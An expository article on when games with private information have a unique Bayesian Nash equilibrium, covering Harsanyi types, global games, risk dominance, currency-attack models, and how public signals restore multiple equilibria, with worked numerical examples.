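# When games with private information have a single, predictable equilibrium, and whether this holds for many interacting AI agents

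## Private information, equilibrium and what "predictable" means

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Players often have private information. For example, a firm knows its own costs but not its rival's, and a depositor may have heard something about the bank that other depositors have not. An analyst who trusts the theory can forecast the outcome if such a game has exactly one equilibrium, but can only list the possible outcomes if it has several. This difference matters for bank runs and for firms entering markets, and it would matter in the same way for large numbers of AI agents (programs that choose and act on their own) whose payoffs depend on one another's choices.

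Private information can lead to an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs. If two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs, the first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it believes the second firm believes about its own costs, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by modelling the situation as if a lottery took place before the game. The lottery draws, for each firm, its costs and whatever it has learnt about its rival. Each firm sees only its own draw, but both know the odds of the whole lottery. Harsanyi called a player's draw its type and the odds the "basic probability distribution", which economists now mostly call the common prior, or just the prior. From its own type and the prior, a player can work out how likely each type of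 the other player is. Beliefs about beliefs follow from the same distribution, so nobody has to write them out level by level. Harsanyi recognised that fitting all beliefs into one prior is a substantive assumption, and also extended the theory to players whose beliefs do not fit.

A player's type is whatever it privately knows that is relevant to its payoff. Often this is a private signal, a noisy observation that only one player receives about a state that matters to everyone, such as the soundness of a bank. A public signal is one that every player sees and knows the others see too.

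A strategy in such a game is a rule that assigns an action to every type a player might have, not just its actual type, because the other players cannot tell which type it is. A best response is a rule that gives a player the highest expected payoff given the other players' rules. The rules form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so that no player expects to gain by changing only its own rule.

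How players' actions affect each other's incentives matters at least as much as who knows what. Actions are strategic complements if one player taking an action gives the others more reason to take it, as when withdrawals from a shaky bank give the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw. If it gives them less reason, the actions are strategic substitutes. Drivers choosing a road are an example, since each additional car makes the road less attractive to the next driver.

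### A two-player example

One small game can show both cases. Two players each choose whether to act. A player who doesn't act gets 0. A player who acts gets *t* − *c*, plus *b* if the other player also acts, where *t* is the player's type and *c* is a cost.

| Payoff to a player | The other acts | The other does not act |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | *t* − *c* + *b* | *t* − *c* |
| Does not act | 0 | 0 |

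The actions are complements if *b* is positive and substitutes if it is negative. When types are private, a player of type *t* expects a payoff of *t* − *c* + *b* × *P* from acting, where *P* is the probability, given *t*, that the other player acts. The player acts if this expected payoff is above zero. In equilibrium, the *P* each player uses matches the probability that the other player's decision rule produces.

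Without private information, *t* is the same for both players and both know it. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 1, this is the investment game that Morris and Shin (2000) take from Carlsson and van Damme to open their survey, *Global Games*. If *t* is above 1, acting is best whatever the other player does; if *t* is below 0, not acting is. Theorists call such ranges of types dominance regions. In between, each player's best action depends on the other's. At *t* = 0.4, a player who acts alone loses 0.6, while two who act together earn 0.4 each. "Both act" is therefore an equilibrium. "Neither acts" is also an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other not to act does best not to act, even though both would be better off if both acted.

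Now let *b* = −1 and let *t* lie between 1 and 2. Two airlines might be looking at a route that can support one carrier but not two. At *t* = 1.5 the airline that enters alone earns 0.5, and if both enter each loses 0.5. Again there are two equilibria, but here they differ in who acts: player 1 alone, or player 2 alone. Nothing in the payoffs distinguishes the two players, so nothing in the payoffs can settle which of them it will be. (Both versions of the game also have an equilibrium in which the players randomise. In the airline case at *t* = 1.5 each enters with probability one half, so that a quarter of the time both enter and lose money, and a quarter of the time the route goes unserved.)

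### Why several equilibria leave no forecast

Econometricians, who try to infer payoffs from observed choices, have stated this problem precisely. De Paula (2012), in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, works with essentially this two-player game and identifies the missing part as a selection rule, which gives the probability of each equilibrium when there is more than one. Any such rule is compatible with the payoffs, so Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls the model incomplete.

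An example that de Paula takes from Jovanovic shows how much this can leave open. In the notation used here, *c* = 1, *b* lies between 0 and 1, and each player's *t* is drawn independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1, with both players seeing both draws. A player who acts alone never gains by it, so "neither acts" is always an equilibrium. "Both act" is also an equilibrium whenever both types are at least 1 − *b*, which happens with probability *b*². With *b* = 0.5, the probability that both players act can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1/4, and even an analyst who knows every payoff exactly cannot narrow that range.

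The analyst is slightly better off when actions are substitutes (*b* is negative), at least with two players. Every equilibrium without randomising then has the same number of players acting, and the equilibria differ only in which players act. De Paula notes that researchers have used this to estimate models of entry by car dealers and airlines from the number of entrants alone. With complements, the number can be either zero or two. But even with substitutes, the number of entrants can vary from one equilibrium to another once there are more players and their payoffs differ.

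Psychology might explain which equilibrium players reach. De Paula quotes the game theorist Roger Myerson, who holds that anything that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium can make them all expect it and so bring it about. The outcome then depends on culture and perception, which the payoffs don't capture. Others are less pessimistic and think some equilibria are more likely than the rest, for instance those that no alternative would improve on for everybody. Either way, the forecast rests on an extra assumption, and de Paula warns that an estimated selection rule is likely to change when policy does.

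Private types do not by themselves guarantee a single equilibrium. In another of de Paula's examples, the types are independent, and neither player learns anything about the other's. In the notation used here, *c* = 3.5, *b* = 10.5, and *t* follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. The game has three symmetric equilibria, in which each player acts with a probability of about 5%, about 20% and close to 100%, respectively. The bonus for acting together is so large compared with the spread of the types that, for most types, what a player expects the other to do outweighs what it privately knows.

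Researchers can sometimes detect multiple equilibria in data. If types are independent and the same equilibrium is always played, the two players' actions are uncorrelated across repeated instances of the game. De Paula reports de Paula and Tang's result that switching between equilibria from one instance to the next produces correlation, which is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. Sweeting used a related idea to study when radio stations schedule their commercials. Stations that want to coordinate may all settle on one time slot in some cities and another slot elsewhere, which produces more bunching within each city than chance would. A weakness of the test is that correlated types would also produce correlated actions.

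### Three senses of "predictable"

Calling a game predictable may mean only that it has one equilibrium. A theorist can prove this from the model alone, without asking how players would reach that equilibrium.

A stronger claim than uniqueness is that the players will reach the equilibrium, by reasoning or by learning. The standard model of reasoning is iterated deletion, which removes the strategies that are never best, then those that are never best against the remaining strategies, and so on. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) explains that games with strategic complements have a largest and a smallest equilibrium, and that iterated deletion removes everything outside the range between them. If such a game has only one equilibrium, reasoning alone therefore leads the players to it. So does a large class of learning processes in which players keep adapting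 to what the others have done, from any starting point. The same result holds for two-player games with strategic substitutes, because reversing the order of one player's actions, for example by counting staying out as the "higher" action, turns the game into one of complements. This doesn't work with three players, because at least two of them must have the same ordering, and their actions are still substitutes for each other.

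In other games, players may be unable to reach an equilibrium even when it is the only one. Foster and Young, in a draft of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, consider matching pennies, in which two people each show heads or tails, one hoping for a match and the other for a mismatch. When the prize is a dollar, the only equilibrium is for each to randomise, showing heads half the time. They then replace the dollar with prizes such as an ice cream cone or a bag of chips, whose value to each player is private and stays fixed from day to day. Randomising is now optimal only for a player whose prediction, based on past play, leaves them exactly indifferent between heads and tails. Because tastes vary continuously and the history so far allows only finitely many predictions, exact indifference has probability zero, so each player shows one side for certain. But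 if both predicted well, the player who wants a mismatch would predict the other's choice and switch, and the other would predict that too, so at least one player's prediction must be wrong. This argument assumes that players look only one day ahead, but the paper's theorem extends it to players who care about the future, whatever their method of learning.

The predictions do fail, but it is less clear how often. According to the draft, somebody predicts badly in almost every period, whereas the abstract published in 2001 claims only that predictions are substantially off "a positive fraction of the time". Kalai and Lehrer had earlier shown that players do learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Nachbar replied that in games like this one it is hard to find plausible beliefs that meet this condition.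 An outsider who cares only about averages may still have a usable forecast, because under some simple learning rules the long-run share of heads in matching pennies approaches the equilibrium share, even though the two players keep misjudging each other.

In the third sense, a forecast is predictable if it survives small mistakes in the analyst's description of what the players know. Nobody knows this exactly, so a forecast that changes with such mistakes is of little use. For example, the game with *b* = 1 and *t* = 0.4 has several equilibria if both players see *t* exactly, but can have just one if each sees *t* with a small private error, and no outsider could tell the two situations apart. Morris and Shin attribute much of the apparent indeterminacy in economic models to two simplifying assumptions, that everyone knows the fundamentals (and knows that everyone does) and that in equilibrium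 everyone is certain what the others will do. They also distinguish between whether small errors leave a single equilibrium and whether a different pattern of errors would leave the same one. Sometimes it would and sometimes it would not, and a theory of robustness that Kajii and Morris developed in 1997 helps to tell which.

### Differing in wants and differing in knowledge

Most uniqueness results require players to differ in some way, and researchers use the word "heterogeneity" for two kinds of difference. Players can differ in what they want. For example, one commuter is in a hurry and another is not, and neither would change their mind on learning how the other feels about the journey. Players can also differ in what they know. Two depositors might both withdraw from a failing bank and both stay with a sound one, but have read their bank's accounts differently. Harsanyi's notion of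 a player's type includes both payoffs and information, which simplifies the mathematics but can make results harder to interpret.

Two quantities help to distinguish them. Dispersion is how widely the types are spread, measured by the standard deviation *s* when types follow a normal distribution. Type correlation, *r*, is how closely one player's type tracks the other's, from 0 for independent types towards 1 for identical ones. Tastes may well be independent, but signals of the same state must be correlated, and *r* approaches 1 as the signals become more accurate.

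Differences in what players want have to be large to produce a single equilibrium. If *b* = 1 and *c* = 1, as before, and the players have independent private types spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, "always act" and "never act" are both equilibria, just as they are when both types are known to be 0.5. If the types are instead spread evenly between −0.5 and 1.5, the only equilibrium is for each player to act if its type is above 0.5. Some types now act, or refuse to, whatever they expect of the other player, and a change in one player's probability of acting moves the other's by only half as much, so expectations no longer reinforce each other enough to sustain a second equilibrium. *On Payoff Heterogeneity in Games with Strategic Complementarities* traces earlier findings of this kind to the same cause, a weakening of the positive feedback between players. It sets aside shocks that are correlated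 across players because they have further effects under private information. Differences in what players know can produce a single equilibrium even when they are tiny, through a different mechanism in which a player's signal leaves it unsure what the other has seen. Morris and Shin, in *Heterogeneity and Uniqueness in Interaction Games*, nonetheless group together the various arguments from heterogeneity under strategic complements, including those for players who meet only their neighbours or are matched at random.

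There are three main ways to establish that a game has a single equilibrium. In coordination games, the global games approach shows that a small private error in what each player sees can be enough. A second approach does not require strategic complements. It uses conditions under which every best response is monotone, meaning that a higher type never takes a lower action, and best responses also bring any two candidate strategies closer together, so there can be only one equilibrium. When players choose a quantity or a price rather than yes or no, a third approach can use concavity conditions on the payoffs to limit how strongly each player's best choice reacts to the others' choices.

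## How small private noise selects one equilibrium in coordination games

If both players in the investment game see that the state is 0.4, "both act" and "neither acts" are both equilibria. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, showed that only one of them remains an equilibrium when each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. They called this a global game because a player who is unsure of the exact payoffs has to consider a class of games. That class includes games in which one action is best whatever the other player does, and the argument starts from those.

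Take *b* = 1 and *c* = 1 again, and let θ be a state that is the same for both players. Acting gives a payoff of θ if the other player also acts and θ − 1 if not, while not acting gives 0. Neither player sees θ. Each sees a private signal *t*, now the player's type, which equals θ plus an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose also, as Morris and Shin do, that every value of θ is equally likely beforehand. No proper probability distribution over the whole number line has this property, but a player's beliefs after seeing a signal are still well defined. If the errors are small, these beliefs are close to what the player would believe under any smooth prior. For a player with signal *t*, θ and the other player's signal both have an expected value of *t*. The other player's signal has a standard deviation of √2 × σ around *t*, because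 both signals contain an error.

### Deleting strategies round by round

Let σ be 0.1. A player with a signal below 0 expects to lose by acting even if the other player is certain to act, so the first round of elimination removes every strategy of acting there. It also removes every strategy of not acting at signals above 1. A player can decide without considering the other only in these two dominance regions.

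In the second round, each player knows that the other never acts below 0, so the most favorable belief a player can still hold is that the other acts at every signal above 0. With that belief, a player whose signal is exactly 0 assigns probability 1/2 to the other acting and expects 0 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2 from acting. At a signal of 0.1, the probability is 0.76 and the expected payoff is still −0.14. The player breaks even at 0.148, where the probability is 0.852, so nobody acts below 0.148. The same reasoning, starting from high signals, shows that everybody acts above 0.852.

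But if nobody acts below 0.148, the most encouraging belief is less encouraging than it was, and the cut-off moves up again.

| Round | Nobody acts below | Everybody acts above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.637 |
| 6 | 0.399 | 0.601 |
| 10 | 0.470 | 0.530 |
| 14 | 0.491 | 0.509 |

Each lower cut-off is the best response to the one before it. The sequence rises towards a cut-off *k* at which a player with signal exactly *k* is indifferent when the other player also uses *k*. That player assigns probability 1/2 to the other acting, so its expected payoff from acting is *k* − 1 + 1/2, which is zero only at *k* = 1/2. The upper cut-offs fall towards a limit that meets the same condition, so both sequences converge to 1/2. The only threshold strategy left is to act if the signal is above 1/2. For other values of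 *c* and positive values of *b*, the same calculation gives a cut-off of *c* − *b*/2.

The condition does not contain σ, so the cut-off is 1/2 whether the errors are large or small, but smaller errors require more rounds of reasoning. With σ = 0.1, fourteen rounds bring the cut-offs to within 0.01 of 1/2. With σ = 0.01, it takes more than a hundred, because a player far inside the undecided range is almost sure that the other player is there too, so each round can only move the edges of the range by about the size of the error.

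The players can choose different actions even when there is a single equilibrium. At θ = 0.6 with σ = 0.1, each player acts with probability 84%, independently of the other once θ is fixed, so exactly one of them acts about 27% of the time. These mismatches become rare as the errors shrink, except when θ is very close to 1/2.

### The belief at the cut-off

The result depends on a player whose signal is exactly at the cut-off believing that the other player's signal is equally likely to be above or below it. Players believe this because both signals scatter around the same θ and, with a flat prior, a player has no reason to think the error in their own signal was high rather than low.

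With many players, the same reasoning applies to a player's belief about their rank in the population. Suppose that acting pays θ − 1 + *l*, where *l* is the share of the others who act. In state θ, the share of players with signals above *t* is 1 − Φ((*t* − θ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is below *z* exactly when θ is below *t* − σΦ⁻¹(1 − *z*). A player with signal *t* gives that event a probability of *z*, so they consider every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. If everyone acts when their signal is above *t*, this share is also the share who act. Its average is one half, so the cut-off is again 1/2.

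Morris and Shin call this belief Laplacian, after Laplace's advice to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely, and they point out that it offers a short cut. A player can estimate the state, assume that every share of the others acting is equally likely, and choose the better action. This produces exactly the equilibrium behaviour, although the assumption is usually false. For example, with σ = 0.1, a player whose signal is 0.7 should expect about 92% of the others to act, but it acts whether it expects 92% or 50%. Players could therefore behave as the theory predicts without working through a hundred rounds of deletion.

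Even a tiny error can change the outcome because it prevents the state θ from being common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose that σ is 0.006 and both players see 0.4. Each is then at least 99% sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 99% sure that both are this sure, and so on through ten levels. If θ were common knowledge at any value above 0.2, "both act" would be an equilibrium. In the global game neither player acts, because this confidence fails at some higher level. Whatever value the players want to be sure that θ exceeds, a player whose signal is just high enough to be sure gives probability 1/2 to the other's signal being too low.

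### Which equilibrium survives

At θ = 0.4, then, neither player acts, even though each would get 0.4 if both acted. They miss out on a higher payoff whenever θ is between 0 and 1/2. Small private noise selects the equilibrium that is safer when a player is unsure what the other will do, which is not always the one with the higher payoff.

The general criterion is risk dominance, which Harsanyi and Selten developed. In a game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each player would suffer by abandoning it alone. At θ = 0.4, a player who abandons "both act" loses 0.4, and one who abandons "neither acts" loses 0.6. The products are 0.16 and 0.36, so "neither acts" is risk dominant. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in every game of this size, even if the players' payoffs differ, iterated deletion leads to the risk-dominant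 equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero, whatever the shape of the error distribution. They did not need to assume that the players' actions are complements, because this is true of any game of this size with two strict equilibria, if necessary after reversing the order of one player's actions.

If we know which equilibrium will be played, we can calculate the cost of changing the outcome. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) considers a planner who wants two players to take part in a project that succeeds only if both do. Suppose taking part costs each player 1, success pays each 1.5, and the planner wants both to take part whenever staying out would leave them with less than 0. If the planner has to allow for every belief the players might hold, it must pay one player the full cost of 1, after which the other joins without a subsidy. In the global game, the planner only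 has to make taking part worthwhile for a player who believes the other will take part with probability one half. This requires a subsidy of 0.25 to each player, or 0.5 in total. In general, each player's subsidy is its cost minus half its payoff from success, even when costs and payoffs differ between players. The subsidies have to be common knowledge because each player relies on the effect of the other's subsidy.

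### What the general theorem requires

*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) extended the result to any number of players and actions and to players with different payoffs. As the errors shrink to zero, only one combination of strategies survives iterated deletion. This result depends mainly on four of the paper's assumptions.

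The argument above requires the actions to be strategic complements. Each round could then consider only the most encouraging belief, because a player that would not act when the others act as often as the surviving strategies allow would not act against any of those strategies. Actions in congestion games are not strategic complements, and private noise works differently there.

Deletion also needs dominance regions at both ends to start. If θ in the investment game could only lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and the players knew this, "always act" and "never act" would both be equilibria however the signals worked. The probability that θ falls in these regions can be very small, though. A player with a signal of 0.4 and an error of 0.01 is practically certain that θ is not below 0, but it still stays out because of a chain of reasoning that starts from the region below 0.

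The theorem also assumes that a higher state makes higher actions more attractive. The highest and lowest strategies that survive each round are then threshold strategies, so each round can proceed by moving their cut-offs. For the case with two actions and identical payoffs, Morris and Shin also assume that a player with the Laplacian belief is indifferent at exactly one state. With two such states, the lower and upper cut-offs could stop at different places.

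Finally, the private signals must be precise. Precision did not matter under the flat prior, but real priors are not flat. A player who sees an unusually high signal and knows that such states are rare will suspect that the signal's error was positive and that the other player's signal is lower. When errors are small, the prior hardly varies over the states the player considers possible, so the belief at the cut-off is again close to one half. In the two-action version, for any margin around the cut-off, however narrow, all surviving strategies agree outside that margin if the errors are small enough. A precise public signal has the opposite effect, because it gives players shared information to coordinate on.

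(The proof follows the same order. It begins with a flat prior and players who care only about their own signal, where uniqueness holds for errors of any size, and then shows that the general game comes close to this one as the errors shrink. It also needs some technical conditions, for instance that errors are independent and bounded and that payoffs do not react too sharply to actions.)

Bank runs, one of the best-known applications, do not quite satisfy the first assumption. While a bank still has cash, each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw. Once withdrawals exceed what the bank can pay, those who withdraw share what is left, so further withdrawals make withdrawing less attractive. Goldstein and Pauzner nevertheless proved that their bank-run model has a single equilibrium. Their proof relies on uniformly distributed errors and on the fact that, as more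 depositors stay, staying switches only once from worse than withdrawing to better. Morris and Shin extended part of this result to a broader class of error distributions. They showed that there is only one symmetric equilibrium in threshold strategies, but did not know whether other kinds of equilibrium might exist. If the first assumption fails right at the cut-off, the threshold equilibrium no longer exists under some error distribution.

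### When the shape of the noise matters

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove that, in general, a single outcome survives as the errors vanish. In the two-player, two-action case, that outcome is also the same for every error distribution, but beyond that case this holds only for some games.

In a three-player example from Morris and Shin, the distribution of the noise affects the players' beliefs but not the outcome. Acting pays θ if both of the others act, θ − 0.2 if one does and θ − 1 if neither does. If all three players' signals have the same kind of error, a player at the cut-off considers zero, one and two others equally likely to act, so is indifferent at θ = 0.4. If players 1 and 2 instead have far more accurate signals than player 3, their signals almost coincide, so player 3 expects either both or neither of them to act. The beliefs at the cut-offs change as follows.

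| Belief at the cut-off | Both others act | One acts | Neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors, any player | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Unequal errors, player 1 or 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Unequal errors, player 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

In each row, a player is indifferent at exactly 0.4. Player 3 has become more optimistic about the others, while players 1 and 2 have become less optimistic. These shifts cancel out because all three players have the same payoffs.

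When payoffs differ, the shifts need not cancel. Carlsson found a game with three players and two actions in which the surviving equilibrium depends on the error distribution, and Frankel, Morris and Pauzner found one with two players and four actions, even though its payoffs are symmetric. Corsetti, Dasgupta, Morris and Shin found the same problem in a model of a currency attack by many small traders and one large one. The surviving outcome depends on how accurate the large trader's signal is relative to the small traders', even when both are very accurate. To predict the outcome of such a game, an analyst would need to know the relative sizes of errors that may all be too small to measure.

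In several classes of games, the selected equilibrium does not depend on the noise. These include games with two actions and any number of players with identical payoffs, and symmetric games with two players and three actions. More generally, it is enough for a game of complements to have a potential, which is a single function that rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. The combination of actions that maximises the potential is then selected whatever the noise.

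### A currency attack

In 1998, Morris and Shin applied this reasoning to currency crises in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*. A government holds its currency at a fixed exchange rate, and many small speculators each decide whether to attack the currency by betting against it. The state θ is the strength of the economy. The government gives up the fixed rate if the share of speculators attacking reaches *a*(θ), which rises with θ because a stronger economy can withstand a larger attack. Attacking costs a speculator *c*, and if the attack succeeds, the speculator gains *G*(θ), the difference between the fixed rate and the lower rate the currency falls to.

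If everyone knows θ, there are three cases. In a very weak economy, the fixed rate falls even without an attack, so everyone attacks. In a very strong one, the rate survives even if everyone attacks, so nobody does. In between, "everyone attacks" and "nobody attacks" are both equilibria, and in older models self-fulfilling expectations determined which one occurred.

Now give each speculator a private signal with a small normal error. Speculators attack when their signal is below some cut-off *t*\*, and the fixed rate falls when the state is below some critical value θ\*. Two conditions determine these numbers. At the critical state, the share of speculators who attack must be just enough to succeed:

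Φ((*t*\* − θ\*)/σ) = *a*(θ\*).

And a speculator whose signal is exactly *t*\* must be indifferent, so the probability of success times the gain must equal the cost. That speculator believes that the state is below θ\* with probability Φ((θ\* − *t*\*)/σ). When the errors are small, the gain at any state it considers possible is close to *G*(θ\*), which gives

Φ((θ\* − *t*\*)/σ) × *G*(θ\*) = *c*.

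The two values of Φ add up to 1, because their arguments differ only in sign. The probability of success in the second equation is therefore 1 − *a*(θ\*), and both σ and *t*\* drop out:

(1 − *a*(θ\*)) × *G*(θ\*) = *c*.

The original paper misstated this condition. Morris and Shin credit Heinemann with finding the error and correcting it.

Suppose *a*(θ) = θ, the gain is always 1, and an attack costs 0.3. The critical state is then 0.7. With σ = 0.01, speculators attack when their signal is below about 0.705. At θ = 0.7, 70% of them see such a signal, which is the share needed for the attack to succeed. A speculator who sees 0.705 thinks the attack has a 30% chance of success, so the expected gain equals the cost. Every state between 0 and 1 had two equilibria without the noise, but now the fixed rate collapses if θ is below 0.7 and survives if θ is above it.

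Because the model has only one outcome at each state, it can also show the effect of a policy. Suppose the government obtains a line of credit that raises the share of speculators needed for a successful attack by 0.1 at every state. The critical state falls to 0.6. At θ = 0.65, an attack now needs 75% of speculators, so it would still succeed if everyone joined, but they no longer attack. The credit line prevents this attack by changing what speculators expect of one another, and the government doesn't have to use it.

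In another of Morris and Shin's models, the same reasoning implies that collateral meant to protect creditors can lower the value of their debt. Creditors decide whether to leave their money in a project or take it out. A creditor who stays receives 1 if the project succeeds, and one who leaves receives some collateral. The project fails if the share of creditors leaving exceeds θ/10, where θ follows a standard normal distribution. Without collateral, the project fails half the time, so the debt is worth 0.5 before θ is known. Collateral worth 0.1 makes leaving more attractive, which raises the probability of failure to 84% and lowers the value of the debt to 0.24.

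### Players with unequal information

So far most players have had signals of the same quality. *EX-Ante Information Heterogeneity in Global Games Models with Application to Team Production* (Kim, Shim and Song, 2025) divides the attackers into a better-informed group and a worse-informed group, each made up of many small players. The payoffs are the same as in the numerical case above, but all players also see a public signal. If the private signals are precise enough relative to the public one, there is a single equilibrium in threshold strategies, with a different cut-off for each group. The proof covers only threshold strategies, but the argument from extreme strategies should rule out others because attacks are complements.

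Whether the better- or worse-informed group attacks more readily, meaning it has the higher cut-off, depends on the cost of attacking and the public signal. If the cost is less than half of the payoff from success and the public signal points to a state no stronger than the critical one, the worse-informed group attacks more readily. Its players rely more on the public signal, which is encouraging, and the low cost makes them willing to attack on weak evidence. If the cost is at least half of the payoff and the public signal points to a state stronger than the critical one, the better-informed group attacks more readily. The proposition does not cover mixed cases, such as a low cost with a discouraging public signal. Kim and colleagues suggest that the GameStop rally of early 2021 was an attack led by less-informed investors, but they do not test the model on it.

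A group can have a higher cut-off without attacking more often. Without the public signal, and with a cost of 0.3, the model's critical state is 0.7 regardless of how many players belong to each group. If the two groups' errors have standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.05, their cut-offs are 0.705 and 0.726, but 70% of each group attacks at the critical state because the worse-informed players' higher cut-off offsets their larger errors. Unequal information changes the critical state only through the public signal, which the two groups weight differently. When the cost of attacking is low and the public signal is encouraging, a larger share of better-informed players or a wider gap in information makes a successful attack less likely. The effect reverses when the cost is high and the signal is discouraging.

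Signals can also be counts of discrete events, unlike in the standard model. Vasconcelos and Touri (2025) study this case in *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations*. Their main example is bacteria, which sense individual molecules to gauge how dense their colony is before switching on a gene. Each agent's count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean proportional to the state. In the simplest version, an agent that activates receives a benefit proportional to the share of agents that activate, minus the state, so agents activate when their count is low. The paper proves that an equilibrium in threshold strategies exists if the benefit is large enough, but does not prove that it is unique. For very large populations, it calculates the game's potential when all agents use the same threshold. In every numerical example, the potential has a single peak, which the paper takes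 as the equilibrium threshold.

However, a single peak does not guarantee a single equilibrium. In one of the examples, the state has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average count is five times the state, and the benefit is twice the share of agents that activate. The peak is at a threshold of 5. By the paper's formulas, an agent that counts 5 molecules expects a cost of 1. If the others activate at counts up to 5, it expects 62% of them to activate and a benefit of 1.24, so it activates too. If they activate only at counts up to 4, it expects 49% and a benefit of 0.99, so it does not activate. Thresholds of 4 and 5 are therefore both equilibria, and so is 6. The earlier argument relied on a player exactly at the cut-off, with the other equally likely to be on either side. When signals are whole numbers, many agents share the same count, and whether they activate can depend on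 what they expect of one another. The range is fairly narrow in this example, since counts of 4 to 6 correspond to states between about 0.8 and 1.2.

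## When shared information brings several equilibria back

The global games argument depends on a player at the cut-off having no idea whether the other player's signal is above or below their own. A public signal helps them guess. Suppose both players in the investment game also see a published forecast that θ is 0.5. A player whose own evidence points to 0.7 should expect the other to be less optimistic, because the other has read the same forecast. Enough shared information of this kind brings back the several equilibria that small private noise removed.

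How much shared information it takes to bring several equilibria back depends on the accuracy of both the public and the private signals. We measure accuracy by precision, which is one over the variance of a signal's error. The public signal *y* has precision *A* and each player's private signal *t* has precision *B*, with normal errors. A player's estimate of θ is then the weighted average (*Ay* + *Bt*)/(*A* + *B*). As before, a player who acts gets θ if the other player also acts and θ − 1 if not.

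### The condition on the two precisions

Morris and Shin proved that this game has a single equilibrium, whatever value the public signal takes, if

*A*²(*A* + *B*) / (*B*(*A* + 2*B*)) ≤ 2π.

If the left side is larger than 2π (about 6.28), the game has several equilibria for some values of the public signal. With *A* = 10 and *B* = 10, the left side is 6.67 and the uniqueness condition fails. With *A* = 10 and *B* = 11, it is 5.97 and the condition holds.

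To see where this comes from, take a player whose estimate is exactly *k*, and suppose the other player acts whenever their estimate is above *k*. The first player expects the other's private signal to be *k* on average. But the other also uses the public signal, so the first player expects the other's estimate to lie somewhere between *k* and *y*. If *k* is above *y*, the other's estimate is probably below *k*, and the other will probably not act. Write γ for the left side of the condition. The probability that the other's estimate is below *k* works out as Φ(√γ(*k* − *y*)), so the player is indifferent when

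*k* = Φ(√γ(*k* − *y*)).

If the public signal carries no information, γ is 0 and the only solution is 1/2, the cut-off with private signals alone. Otherwise the right side rises with *k*, most steeply at *k* = *y*, where its slope is √(γ/2π). The left side has a slope of 1, so the two sides are equal at only one value of *k* if √(γ/2π) is at most 1, but can be equal at three values if it is greater than 1.

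With *A* = *B* = 10 and a public signal of 0.5, the three solutions for the cut-off are 0.34, 0.50 and 0.66. A player at the lowest cut-off thinks the other will act with probability 66%, because the public signal is above the cut-off and pulls the other's estimate up. A player at the highest cut-off thinks the probability is only 34%. In each case, the belief makes the player indifferent between acting and not acting.

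The condition only just fails here, so several equilibria exist only if the public signal is within about 0.002 of 0.5. If *A* rises to 20 while *B* stays at 10, several equilibria exist for any public signal between about 0.33 and 0.67.

Ui (2024), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, solves the condition for the lowest private precision that guarantees a single equilibrium. His formula gives these values:

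| Public precision *A* | Lowest private precision *B* | Standard deviation of public error | Largest standard deviation of private error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 840 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 80,000 | 0.032 | 0.0035 |

The private precision needed for a single equilibrium grows roughly with the square of the public precision. Private signals can therefore be less precise than the public signal when the public signal is imprecise, but they must be much more precise when it is precise. The limit is 2π/*b*², where *b* is the bonus for acting together, so a larger bonus makes the condition stricter, and doubling *b* divides the limit by four.

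Public information can have a large effect even when the equilibrium is unique. Let *A* be 1,000 and *B* be 250,000, so that the condition holds easily and the public signal has a weight of only 0.4% in anyone's estimate. If the public signal is 0.48, the cut-off is 0.526. Suppose θ is 0.51, so that the public signal's error is about one standard deviation. Almost every private signal will be within 0.01 of θ, and both players would act if there were no public signal. The public signal stops them both from acting, because each knows that the other has also seen slightly discouraging news.

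Morris and Shin cite indirect evidence for this effect from advertising. Everyone who sees an advertisement during the Super Bowl knows that millions of others have seen it too. This shared knowledge should matter more to sellers of products that people prefer when others choose them too, such as a type of computer or a beer to drink with friends, than to sellers of batteries. Chwe found that sellers of such products do pay more per viewer to reach large audiences.

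### Prices that reveal what traders know

Public precision may not stay fixed as private signals improve, since people often learn from prices, and prices reflect what others privately know. Angeletos and Werning (2004), in *Crises and Prices*, add a financial market to the model of a currency attack. With an ordinary public signal, their attack game has a single equilibrium when *A*²/*B* is at most 2π. They then let speculators trade an asset that pays θ before deciding whether to attack, and the asset's price replaces the public signal.

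Speculators buy more of the asset the further their private signals are above the price. They also trade more aggressively when their signals are accurate, because the asset is then less risky for them. More accurate private signals therefore make the price follow θ more closely, although random changes in the asset's supply prevent it from revealing θ exactly.

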